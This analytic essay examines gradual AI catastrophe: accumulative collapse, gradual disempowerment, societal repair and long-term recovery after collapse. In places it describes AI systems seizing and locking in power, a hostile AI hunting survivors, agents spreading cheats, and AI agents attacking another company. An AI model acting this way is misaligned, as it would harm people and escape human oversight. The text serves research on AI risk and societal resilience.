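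A pension fund can fail without a final trigger. If it has $10 million, earns nothing on its investments and pays out $1 million more each year than it receives, it will run out of money in ten years, even without a stock market crash. The payment that empties the fund is no larger than the ones before it, and cancelling that payment would only delay the failure.

Such a collapse does not fit Kasirzadeh's definition well, because the only candidate for a triggering event is the latest in a long series of small harms. It would also be harder to prevent. A weak society that still has a healthy state can survive as long as people protect it from large shocks. Once the healthy state is gone, this protection no longer helps, and people have to reduce the harms or repair the damage.

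Gradual catastrophes with no final trigger are probably rare, since societies have shocks all the time and one of them would usually topple a weak society before gradual decline did. They would also be hard to recognise afterwards. Some minor mishap will always have happened shortly before the end, and a historian could easily mistake it for the cause.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, a catastrophe in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until people can no longer influence any of them. Nothing has to collapse, and no AI system needs to plot against anyone. Companies, officials and consumers choose AI because it is better or cheaper, and those who refuse lose out to those who adopt it.

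The argument begins with why large institutions serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting. Institutions also need people to do the work, which gives them a reason to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI did the work, institutions would no longer need people. Deliberate influence would weaken too, since a strike achieves little when AI can replace the strikers.

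People are both the economy's main workers and its main customers. For over a century, about 60 percent of American GDP has gone to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. A person can buy coffee because she earns money, and farmers, drivers and baristas supply it to earn money too. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

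Employers would have strong reasons to replace human workers with AI. They can copy an AI worker, whereas a human expert needs years of training. They also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff that mostly have no equivalent for AI. Expectations could speed up automation too. If students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, they stop investing in the skills it requires, and fewer people can then compete with AI.

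Rising wages would not be a reliable sign that all was well. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow early in automation and then collapse before machines can do every task.

The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people might be richer than they are now, thanks to shares or welfare payments, but would direct a shrinking part of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, though entertainment might still be abundant. Only absolute disempowerment would look like a disaster to most people living through it.

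Humans may lose power even if they own the machines. To illustrate this, Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, because the aristocrats lost influence but generally did not go hungry.

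Culture has a different safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing and spreading somewhat like organisms. A harmful ideology can spread widely, but if it ruins its followers, it eventually runs out of them. AI systems that created, shared and acted on ideas by themselves could keep an ideology going without human followers, which would remove this limit.

Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, and their writing ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make even Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model, behave similarly. The harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behavior. The case shows that a cultural pattern can spread through AI systems, and that people could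 still correct this one.

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers, police and officials. A government that mistreats workers loses revenue, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI businesses paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, a government would risk less by ignoring its citizens. Elections could continue while AI systems drafted the laws, interpreted them and advised politicians on which ones to pass.

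The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, where outside income such as oil revenue funds the government and lets it be less responsive to its people. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil, so outside income doesn't by itself make a government unaccountable. But even the most repressive oil state needs human soldiers and officials, and AI could remove that dependence too.

People might hope to use one of these three systems to correct another, for instance by voting for a tax on AI businesses. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would work for long, because the system being corrected can use its own money and power to influence the one correcting it. The tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to influence public attitudes and government policy, and AI businesses could do the same.

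Fixing a problem in one system can also create a problem in another. If the state taxes AI profits and shares them out, people keep an income, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them for taxes. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains more control over what they read and believe. The incentives to replace people also operate in the economy, culture and the state at the same time, so people may not have a secure position in one from which to recover the others.

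This is an argument about incentives, and it includes no estimate of how strong they are relative to the opposing forces. Evidence on jobs up to mid-2026 shows no widespread displacement of workers, which suggests that the economic part has not got far. But that evidence is a weak guide to a future in which AI can do nearly everything. It is also uncertain how hard people would resist.

Institutions in Kasirzadeh's scenario are too weak to survive a shock, whereas in gradual disempowerment they may survive every shock and carry on without needing people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that past regimes that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed because they relied on those people. The possibility of collapse limited how badly institutions could treat anyone. A long blackout might even interrupt gradual disempowerment by shutting down the data centres that an AI-run economy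 depends on and forcing people to run things themselves again.

This is a good reason not to merge the two ideas. *Why do we need social singularity?* groups them partly because both assume uninterrupted progress in AI, but a worldwide collapse would probably interrupt that progress.

### When did the catastrophe happen?

If a superintelligence attacked without warning, the triggering event, the point of no return and the visible suffering or destruction could all come within minutes of each other. In a gradual catastrophe, they could be years apart.

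Suppose a society in the 20 percent row of the table loses its last means of repairing itself in 2035, so that it will eventually collapse. In 2041 a large bank fails, the failure spreads through the economy, and food shortages begin in 2043. An inquiry would probably blame the bank and might recommend better supervision of banks. But the last good chance to avert the collapse was before 2035, when the bank was still sound and nobody was short of food.

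A catastrophe may have no triggering event. In a 2024 forecast that Kulveit and colleagues quote, the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a 50 percent chance, in addition to the risk from other AI dangers, that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He thought people would most likely cede control between 2030 and 2040, and that the last of them would die between 2040 and 2050, from pollution, exhausted resources, war or some combination of these.

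These probabilities and dates are one person's guesses, but they make a useful example. If people irreversibly lost control in 2033 and the last of them died in 2048, the point of no return would have come fifteen years before extinction. The economy might well have been booming in 2034, and anyone who waited for a dramatic event before acting would have been too late.

People can also see a disaster without knowing that it is permanent. In Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case, a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim. People organise a resistance, unaware that the regime's AI technology makes it impossible to overthrow. They may find this out years later, or never. Greaves thinks the existential catastrophe happened at the takeover, and that discovering the truth would only provide evidence of it. By the same reasoning, a gradual catastrophe happens at the point of no return,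 which is also when Ord says it happens.

A gradual catastrophe may not become irreversible at a sharp moment. Cappelen and colleagues write of "points of no return" in the plural, because every year of AI development embeds the technology more deeply in society and makes it harder to remove. A country might lose the ability to run its banks without AI several years before it lost the ability to run its hospitals. Each loss might be tolerable, and nobody could say which one made recovery impossible.

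### What remains of the distinction

Vredenburgh had suggested that *AI Survival Stories* might not properly address risks that build up slowly and leave people alive but badly off. Cappelen and colleagues reply that speed and outcome are "cross-cutting" distinctions, so either speed can go with either outcome. A sudden nuclear war could leave survivors at bare subsistence, while AI systems could accumulate power slowly and then kill everyone at once. Cappelen and colleagues add that their argument can cover slow catastrophes because its time horizon is thousands of years, so it would include fairly weak AI systems driving humanity to extinction over several centuries.

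Speed doesn't determine the outcome. AI systems could gain power slowly, for example, and the build-up could still end abruptly, so a graph of deaths over time would not show which pathway had caused them. But AI systems slowly gaining power is different from society being slowly damaged, because excellent hospitals, courts and power grids would protect people much better against a collapse than against AI systems that had already grown powerful.

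Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that AI would leave people alive in permanent misery. They ask why competition for resources, if it pushed people down to subsistence, wouldn't push them further, to extinction. This fairly challenges the idea that absolute disempowerment could be stable, and it fits Critch's forecast. It has less force against relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have lost control. Relative disempowerment might still become absolute later, since people without influence could do little to prevent it.

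A better way to separate the pathways is to imagine removing either the final event or the build-up. In the paperclip story, the catastrophe wouldn't happen without the superintelligence, which would have destroyed a healthy society as well as a fragile one. When a modest shock topples a badly weakened society, removing that shock would only delay the collapse, because another would soon have done the same. Without the years of damage, the original shock would have been a brief setback. Kasirzadeh's scenario is somewhere in between, because the attack is so large that both it and the build-up may have been necessary.

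When a gradual build-up weakens society before a final attack, the distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes is a matter of degree. Suppose an attack has a 30 percent chance of permanently destroying a healthy society and a 90 percent chance of destroying a weakened one. The build-up triples the risk, but a 30 percent risk would have existed anyway. People could have reduced the risk by preventing either the attack or the build-up, and calling the catastrophe only decisive or only accumulative would leave out one of these options.

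The sceptic is therefore wrong about catastrophes with replaceable triggers, but partly right about Kasirzadeh's own example. Gradual disempowerment has no final event to remove, so it falls outside her definition, which requires both a trigger and a collapse. She could drop these requirements and count it as accumulative, or treat it as one of the other pathways she allows for. The second option seems better, because different evidence bears on collapse and on disempowerment. If a society recovered quickly from every blackout and bank failure, we would have a reason to doubt that it was close to collapse, but no reason to think that people were still in control.

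## How societies respond to harm and can halt its build-up

A build-up of harm ends in collapse only if people fail to reverse it in time, and they usually try. In August 2026 Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argued in *Why do we need social singularity?* that writers on gradual AI catastrophes overlook these attempts. He says the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include reinforcing feedback but not balancing feedback, the responses that reduce harm, and so depict a society sliding into disaster "without meaningful opposition".

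The charge that accounts of accumulative catastrophe overlook society's response is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh's graph dips when reforms succeed, and she describes citizens resisting surveillance before the government wears them down. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and votes, and explain why they expect each to lose force. But they say little about unions, parties or protest movements, and nobody in this debate has estimated how strong the response would be.

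### How people could change the course of AI

Jedlička blames technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's view that an invention opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it.

How people respond to harm depends partly on what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička says that, similarly, whom the public blames for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI really caused them.

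Beliefs can also lead people to organise, which prompts their opponents to organise too. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, facing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the workers earlier machines displaced.

Some early choices are hard to undo, a pattern economists call path dependence. British railway companies fought over how far apart to lay their rails, and Parliament settled the dispute with the Gauge Act of 1846. Jedlička expects some of today's decisions about AI, such as whether companies let anyone download their models, to be similarly lasting.

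The European Union has strict AI laws and strong protection for workers, the Chinese Communist Party controls both AI and public debate about it, and the United States relies largely on voluntary standards. Given these differences, Jedlička expects AI to spread faster in some places than in others, and doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

He also considers how people feel about AI systems they live with. In a study he cites by Nozawa and colleagues, children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Such attachment could turn people into loyalists. Others may feel that AI restricts their freedom and fight to get it back, a response psychologists call reactance, and some of them could become radicals.

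Jedlička thinks all this could lead to a "social singularity", an upheaval that people cause because they expect a technological singularity, whether or not one ever happens. Many writers use "technological singularity" for a hypothetical threshold at which AI transforms the world. Protest counts as a social singularity only if it becomes strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. A prediction of superintelligence could then turn out false because it frightened people into preventing superintelligence. The upheaval could also fail and leave the existing order stronger for decades.

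These mechanisms make the future harder to predict, but not necessarily safer. A bank run is a reinforcing feedback loop. Attachment would lead people to defend AI, and path dependence can preserve a bad choice as easily as a good one. Conflict may also do damage, like the riots in Kasirzadeh's scenario. The differences between countries are better evidence against a worldwide collapse, because a country that adopted AI cautiously might stay healthy and help others recover.

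Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before an uprising interrupts them. He also warns of survivorship bias, since societies have often escaped technological traps before but may be less lucky with an AI more intelligent than people.

### How much repair is enough?

People don't have to undo all the harm to prevent a collapse. Suppose that AI causes 5 points of new damage a year, and that a society reaches its threshold at 40 points. If people repair 20 percent of the existing damage each year, they repair more as the damage grows. Damage then levels off at 25 points, below the threshold, because 20 percent of 25 is 5.

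| New damage per year | Share repaired per year | Level at which damage would settle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 25 | Never reaches 40 |
| 5 | 10% | 50 | Reaches 40 in year 16 |
| 10 | 20% | 50 | Reaches 40 in year 8 |
| 10 | 40% | 25 | Never reaches 40 |

Repair catches up with damage before the threshold is reached if the share that people repair is larger than the yearly damage divided by the threshold. In the first two rows, that means more than 12.5 percent. The numbers are invented, but the condition applies to any response of this kind.

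A strong response can also come too late. Without repair, 5 points of harm a year add up to 40 in eight years, so a society that began repairing 20 percent a year in the tenth year would already have crossed the threshold.

### What past resistance achieved

In the best-known historical cases Jedlička cites, resistance did not stop the technology. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, broke the machines that threatened their work. In the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834, rioters destroyed threshing machines. Jedlička says the direct impact of such revolts was "often short-lived". He uses these cases to show that people resist, which is easier than showing that they succeed.

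Societies can be slow to repair harm, as the textile workers' later history shows. According to The Geneva Observer's *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, hand weavers' wages fell by more than half once machines could weave. Hundreds of thousands stayed in the trade anyway, because Britain didn't create enough other well-paid jobs until the railways took off in the 1830s.

Accounts differ on how typical the weavers were. Many historians describe an "Engels's pause", in which British productivity rose while wages stagnated. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, from a think tank that favours new technology, calls this account "at best contested". Even if most workers did better than the account suggests, the weavers still fared very badly for a few decades.

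Other responses kept the technology but changed the terms of its use. The journalist Derek Thompson mentions American meatpacking and coal mining, which both had a dangerous early period before regulators imposed order. Marxist movements used Marx's analysis of industrial society to justify their campaigns for workers, and Jedlička thinks this mobilisation contributed to major conflicts of the twentieth century. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI.

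Changing how a society uses AI may be enough to prevent an accumulative catastrophe, because the damage comes from particular harms rather than from AI's existence. A country could keep using AI while supporting people who lose work to it and testing the software its hospitals use. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, adds that governments now have policy tools they lacked in the early nineteenth century. Whether governments use these tools depends on political will, and so far they have largely let corporations decide the direction of AI.

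Some repairs have been much quicker. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. But the crash was a single harm that everyone could see, and a gradual loss of trust in courts or newspapers has no such obvious remedy.

### Does slow adoption leave time to adapt?

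If AI spreads slowly, people have longer to deal with each harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to spread slowly. They call AI "normal" like electricity and the internet, meaning that it is powerful but people can and should stay in control of it.

In their account, a new AI method has little effect on society until somebody turns it into a useful product, people adopt it, and organisations change how they work. The last step can take decades. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers.

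Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Epic's sepsis prediction tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to be cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor take gradual social harms very seriously but think such harms are unlikely to be existential.

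The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance much faster, replied that this argument was based on the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Doctors, for example, don't have to wait for their hospital to buy a system. The group's 2025 reply cites an already old study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

The AI Futures Project also thinks adoption by AI companies, governments and militaries matters far more than adoption by everyone else. AI companies can use their newest models immediately. The group expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks the companies could then use superintelligence to overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

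In a later guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that counting users exaggerates how much has changed. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included having it transcribe their notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, repeatedly building better versions of itself.

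Newer figures are inconclusive. Generative AI is already common in French firms, but American payrolls show no widespread job losses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives two possible explanations for rapid uptake with little effect on the whole economy. Organisations may be slow to integrate AI, or the economy may be at the start of a J-curve, in which a technology's large gains arrive only after a delay.

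Slow adoption of AI would protect people from some harms better than others. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing damage. Cyberattacks could therefore spread quickly while schools and hospitals are slow to adopt defences.

Institutions that are slow to adopt AI may also be slow to repair its damage, and so may not respond in time. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a slow institution is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

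### Responses in 2026

Many people already worry about AI's effect on jobs. Jedlička mentions that some opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to sabotage models by adding corrupted material to their training data. He thinks current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI but could grow if they combined with other grievances.

Most resistance is less dramatic. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) examines how people online talk about "AI slop", their name for low-quality AI-generated content. They described cancelling subscriptions, signing petitions, reporting content and leaving videos halfway through because of intrusive AI images. Leaving early may lead the platform to recommend those videos less. It was uncertain whether any of these actions worked.

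Public anger doesn't always get harms fixed. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that technology companies do much to spread the panic about AI and benefit from it, because fear of AI as one enormous force distracts people from the harm particular products do and strengthens the companies' influence over regulation. If so, opposition could grow for years without much reducing the yearly damage.

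Governments have responded unevenly. The European Union places strict requirements on high-risk AI, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attack on another company. But Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete action from the US federal government, even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame this on vetoes and procedures that have accumulated over decades and make it hard for many agencies to act together. They want governments to invest in resilience, for example by helping schools, hospitals and power grids to find their own security flaws.

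The clearest measurements of balancing feedback from 2026 come from experiments on AI agents, not people. In Vaid's experiments, warnings from honest agents limited the spread of cheating, but they mostly failed once the system had accepted a cheat. If human institutions behave similarly, an early response would achieve much more than a late one of the same strength.

### When AI weakens the response

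People won past reforms with strikes, votes, protests and public argument, and AI may weaken all of these. Employers who can replace strikers with AI have less reason to negotiate. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it could exert pressure. If a change like this halved the share of damage that people repair, the society in the first row of the table would move to the second row and eventually collapse.

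A society also needs time to learn how a new technology can mislead it. Kulveit and colleagues say that people slowly and painfully developed "cultural antibodies" to spam, social media addiction and crude propaganda bots. AI could produce new kinds of deception faster than people learn to recognise them. If voters can't agree on what is happening, they will also struggle to agree on a remedy.

Competition also discourages restraint. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its military rivals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists public backlash, accidents and regulation among the things that could plausibly slow AI down, but notes that these competitive pressures work against slowing down alone. The problem is easier to solve within a country, where one law can bind every company, than between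 countries that don't trust one another.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a government that loses its ability to respond. AI draws officials' attention to whatever is most visible, so each crisis takes money and experts away from prevention. Eventually nobody has the expertise to challenge the AI's decisions. In the simulation, the loss becomes irreversible within 15–20 years. Combining formal ways to contest decisions with guaranteed attention to important but less visible problems delays that point to 25–35 years but doesn't prevent it.

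The simulation shows what would happen if damage wore down the capacity for repair in this way, but it isn't evidence that real governments behave like this. Even if its assumptions hold, the delay is valuable because people could use an extra decade to find a remedy that the simulation leaves out.

AI can also make repair faster. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years been far better than people at finding software flaws, and that anyone, including criminals, could download them. Defenders had the advantage because they used the same tools and had better access to their own systems. Large technology companies have the money and skilled staff this required, but many small hospitals don't.

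## When damage can no longer be undone

Civilisations have collapsed many times, and humanity has survived each time. A critic can therefore accept almost all of the accumulative hypothesis, including the years of interacting harms and the final shock, but argue that people would rebuild after a breakdown due to AI, so it would be terrible but not existential. Kasirzadeh treats this as the first objection to her own argument.

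### What past collapses show

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity, as Sabin Roman explains in *Theories and Models*. An empire that breaks up into villages has collapsed by this definition, even if the villagers eat well and their descendants build another empire. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of collapses over thousands of years, Luke Kemp argues that they often turned out better for the general population than for the richest 1 percent.

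Even enormous losses of life have not stopped societies from recovering. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans. It killed about a tenth of the world's population according to the video channel A Happier World's summary of a chapter of Will MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, or possibly 20 percent according to Undark's (2020) review of Ord's *The Precipice*. Europe's population took two centuries to recover, but the plague did little to slow the continent's economic and technological development. Hiroshima regained its population within about ten years of the atomic bomb, while Rome took some 1,400 years to exceed its ancient peak.

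*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) describes a study by Riris and colleagues that used radiocarbon dates to estimate how populations rose and fell over the past 30,000 years. Most declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took 2,000. Populations that had declined more often tended to recover faster, which worries Jehn because modern civilisation has had little practice at recovering.

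This is good evidence that humanity is resilient, but weaker evidence that a particular civilisation is. Luisa Rodriguez points out in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* that many societies never recovered. Humanity survived their loss because it consisted of many separate groups. None of the historical collapses was global, and no known collapse killed more than about a fifth of the world's people. There is also a selection effect, because anyone living in an industrial civilisation will find that their own ancestors recovered.

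### The reply from interconnection

Kasirzadeh replies that past civilisations were far less connected than today's. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life around the world. An AI-driven collapse in one sector or region could spread just as quickly.

COVID-19 is evidence that a collapse could spread globally, but it doesn't explain why the collapse would last. The world's economies recovered from the pandemic. Trade and travel resumed, and the same connections that spread the virus also helped scientists share data and companies deliver vaccines.

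Kemp's publisher, Penguin, makes a similar unsupported inference. It says today's systems are so fast, complex and interconnected that a future collapse would probably be "global, swift and irreversible". Speed and interconnection are reasons to expect a collapse to be global and swift, but they don't explain why it would be irreversible. Kemp's American publisher says only that the collapse is likely to be "long-lasting", which is easier to defend.

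Interconnection could still slow a recovery by leaving nobody outside to help. Hiroshima could get help from the rest of Japan. China cut the share of its workers in agriculture from about 80 percent to 25 percent in 50 years because it could borrow technology from countries that had already industrialised. Jehn estimates that the same transition typically takes about 500 years without such help. A global collapse might therefore make this part of the recovery ten times slower, but not impossible.

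A collapse would also break many of the connections that had spread it. Survivors in New Zealand would no longer depend on a bank in London or a chip factory in Taiwan. They would be poorer, but a later failure elsewhere would be less likely to reach them. So Kasirzadeh's reply also needs a mechanism that stops people from rebuilding after the original damage is over.

### Too few survivors, or too little knowledge

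The most obvious way for a collapse to become permanent is for the survivors to die out. Rodriguez judged how likely each of three catastrophes was to cause extinction within about a generation.

| People killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
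| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. She bases these judgments on reading, interviews and rough calculations, and presents them as a first step. They don't account for a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation.

Her main reason for optimism is that survivors would be scattered. Suppose 8 million people remain, in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 45 percent, but that requires believing that a group of 100,000 people would almost certainly leave no survivors. A population needs perhaps 100 to 1,000 people to avoid dangerous inbreeding.

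The weak point is the assumption that the fates of different groups of survivors are independent. A drought in Kenya doesn't ruin a harvest in Chile, but a worldwide change in climate or a lasting disease could harm both. A hostile AI that searched for survivors would link their fates even more closely. That would make extinction more plausible on the decisive pathway than after an accumulative collapse, which may not involve such an AI.

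People might also survive the collapse and then starve because they don't know how to live without supermarkets. Rodriguez describes how the more than 100 explorers of the Franklin expedition, stranded in the Arctic, died because they lacked the hunting techniques that let the Inuit thrive there. AI could make such ignorance more common if people spend decades relying on its advice instead of learning for themselves, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of knowledge collapse.

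But Rodriguez estimates that between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow their own food. In the catastrophe that kills half of humanity, she expects more than 50 million people to have the knowledge and resources to survive this way. Others could learn while living on leftover supplies, which she expects to last between one and ten years for some of them. People are much more likely to forget how to make computer chips than how to grow potatoes. Forgetting how to make chips would delay a full recovery, but books and abandoned machines would help people relearn it.

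### Rebuilding without easy coal

If the survivors are reduced to hunting and gathering, Jehn estimates that returning to an industrial society would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. This combines roughly 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to develop complex states and 500 to industrialise. The estimate assumes good conditions, such as a stable, warm climate, and that people do go through all three stages.

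Industrialisation is the stage of recovery most likely to fail. It arguably began independently only once, in Britain, and historians still disagree about why. Britain had coal near the surface, and people have since burned much of the world's most accessible coal. According to A Happier World's summary of his chapter, MacAskill expects that 80 million survivors would have great difficulty industrialising if coal became hard to reach. A commenter on Jehn's post argues that industrial society was only possible because of fossil fuels, so a second one is unlikely.

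Survivors would, however, inherit useful materials and knowledge. They could melt down cars and bridges instead of finding and smelting ore. They would also know that engines and electricity were possible, which would save a lot of searching. Jehn points out that Europeans had the skill to make wheelbarrows long before they did, but lacked the idea. MacAskill concludes that people would probably re-industrialise even if 99 percent of them died, though it might take centuries.

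Jehn is less sure, and thinks people would probably return to a pre-industrial level but might not get further. This is probably the hardest of these disputes to settle, because the industrial revolution has happened only once. If recovery did stop there, the result would be one of Bostrom's crunches. Depleted coal would be what made the collapse permanent, however, whether AI or something else had caused it.

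### Wars among the survivors

A war like those at the end of Kasirzadeh's scenario could make a recoverable collapse permanent by destroying the places that had escaped the first disaster. Weapons would outlast the governments that controlled them, and desperate leaders might be more willing to use them.

Rodriguez's second case already includes something like a nuclear war with a severe nuclear winter. She expects the cooling to last a decade at most and to affect some regions much less than others, so people in parts of the Southern Hemisphere could keep farming. Large modern wars also need fuel, factories and communications, and a deep collapse would interrupt all three. The dangerous period is probably early on, when governments are failing but their arsenals still work.

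Repeated collapses are a more serious problem. If humanity has a 95 percent chance of recovering from each one, its chance of recovering from ten in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The 95 percent figure is invented, and people might get better at recovering as they learn from each disaster. But a single recovery would not show that the danger had passed.

### Regimes and machines that keep power

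A society could fail to recover because too many people have died or its coal mines are empty. It could also fail because someone prevents people from repairing it, even when they have everything they need.

Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, the army changed sides, the economy failed or a foreign power intervened. AI could remove some of these weaknesses, for instance by replacing the soldiers who might change sides. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. He also thinks AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

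The best objection to the idea that AI could make a regime permanent is that the regime would have to control the whole world to be secure. If one country stays free, it can grow richer, shelter exiles and show everyone else an alternative. Rulers who use AI also have to keep control of it, and may quarrel over who gives the orders. A regime may look permanent to its subjects only because they haven't discovered its weaknesses.

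AI systems that held power themselves would not need to solve the problem of succession. Writers call a state of affairs that sustains itself in this way "lock-in". In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky says one of the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century is the idea that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. He admits that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it.

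Jess Riedel, a physicist whose informal notes Karnofsky had relied on, later developed the argument with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that human-level AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and have institutions pursue them competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors see things differently. An AI institution could store its goals digitally in many places, so that a disaster in one place would destroy only one copy. It could also correct copying errors and check new decisions against the original goals.

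The argument holds only if the institution is already so dominant that no rival can overthrow it, and if its AI systems reliably do what it wants, which developers cannot yet guarantee. "Trillions of years" is a claim about what would be feasible, not a forecast.

Unreliable goals would be less reassuring if AI systems had taken power from everyone, because people would be excluded whether or not those goals changed. To make humanity's loss permanent, the systems would only have to remain strong enough to stop people from regaining control. If the systems fought one another, people might get a chance to regain it, but they could equally become casualties.

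Lock-in is the most convincing explanation of how damage could become permanent, because a locked-in regime would actively resist repair. But lock-in is hard to reconcile with the collapse in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, since a breakdown deep enough to destroy a global regime's data centres and power stations would also bring down the regime. Gradual disempowerment does not raise this problem because it leaves that infrastructure running.

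The two can be combined if the collapse is uneven. Years of AI harms might ruin most countries while one government or company kept its power supply, factories and AI. It could then take over its neighbours and prevent them from rebuilding independently. Kasirzadeh doesn't describe this, and it requires an extra step that might not happen, but it explains how the damage in her hypothesis could become permanent better than blackouts and riots alone do.

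Recovery from a collapse could still end badly if, for example, survivors rebuilt the factories but not the courts. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*, summarised it in a comment on A Happier World's post. He considers both extinction after a collapse and an unrecoverable collapse unlikely, though he can't rule them out. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they could be much worse for humanity's future than today's.

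### How long is permanent?

A recovery time of 5,000 years is about 200 generations. The loss would be permanent for everyone alive when the collapse happened and for any descendants they could imagine, but not for the species. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, the delay would take up 0.5% of that time.

The length of the delay matters less than whether recovery comes before extinction. Suppose a collapsed humanity has a constant yearly chance *a* of recovering and a constant yearly chance *b* of dying out. Then

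chance of recovering first = a / (a + b)

Let *a*, the yearly chance of recovery, be 1 in 5,000, to match Jehn's estimate. Modern humans have existed for around 200,000 years, so let *b*, the yearly chance of extinction, be 1 in 200,000. The chance of recovering before extinction is then about 98 percent. If hardship made extinction ten times as likely each year, that chance would still be 80 percent. But if *b* stayed at 1 in 200,000 and the lack of coal reduced *a* to the same value, the chance of recovering first would fall to 50 percent.

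The formula is crude, because neither chance would stay constant, but it shows how different kinds of damage can make a collapse permanent. War and a ruined climate mainly increase the chance of extinction, while depleted coal and a regime that suppresses every revolt reduce the chance of recovery. If people could survive indefinitely, any fixed chance of recovery, however small, would eventually lead to recovery. So hysteresis, which makes a collapse hard to reverse, isn't enough on its own to make the collapse existential.

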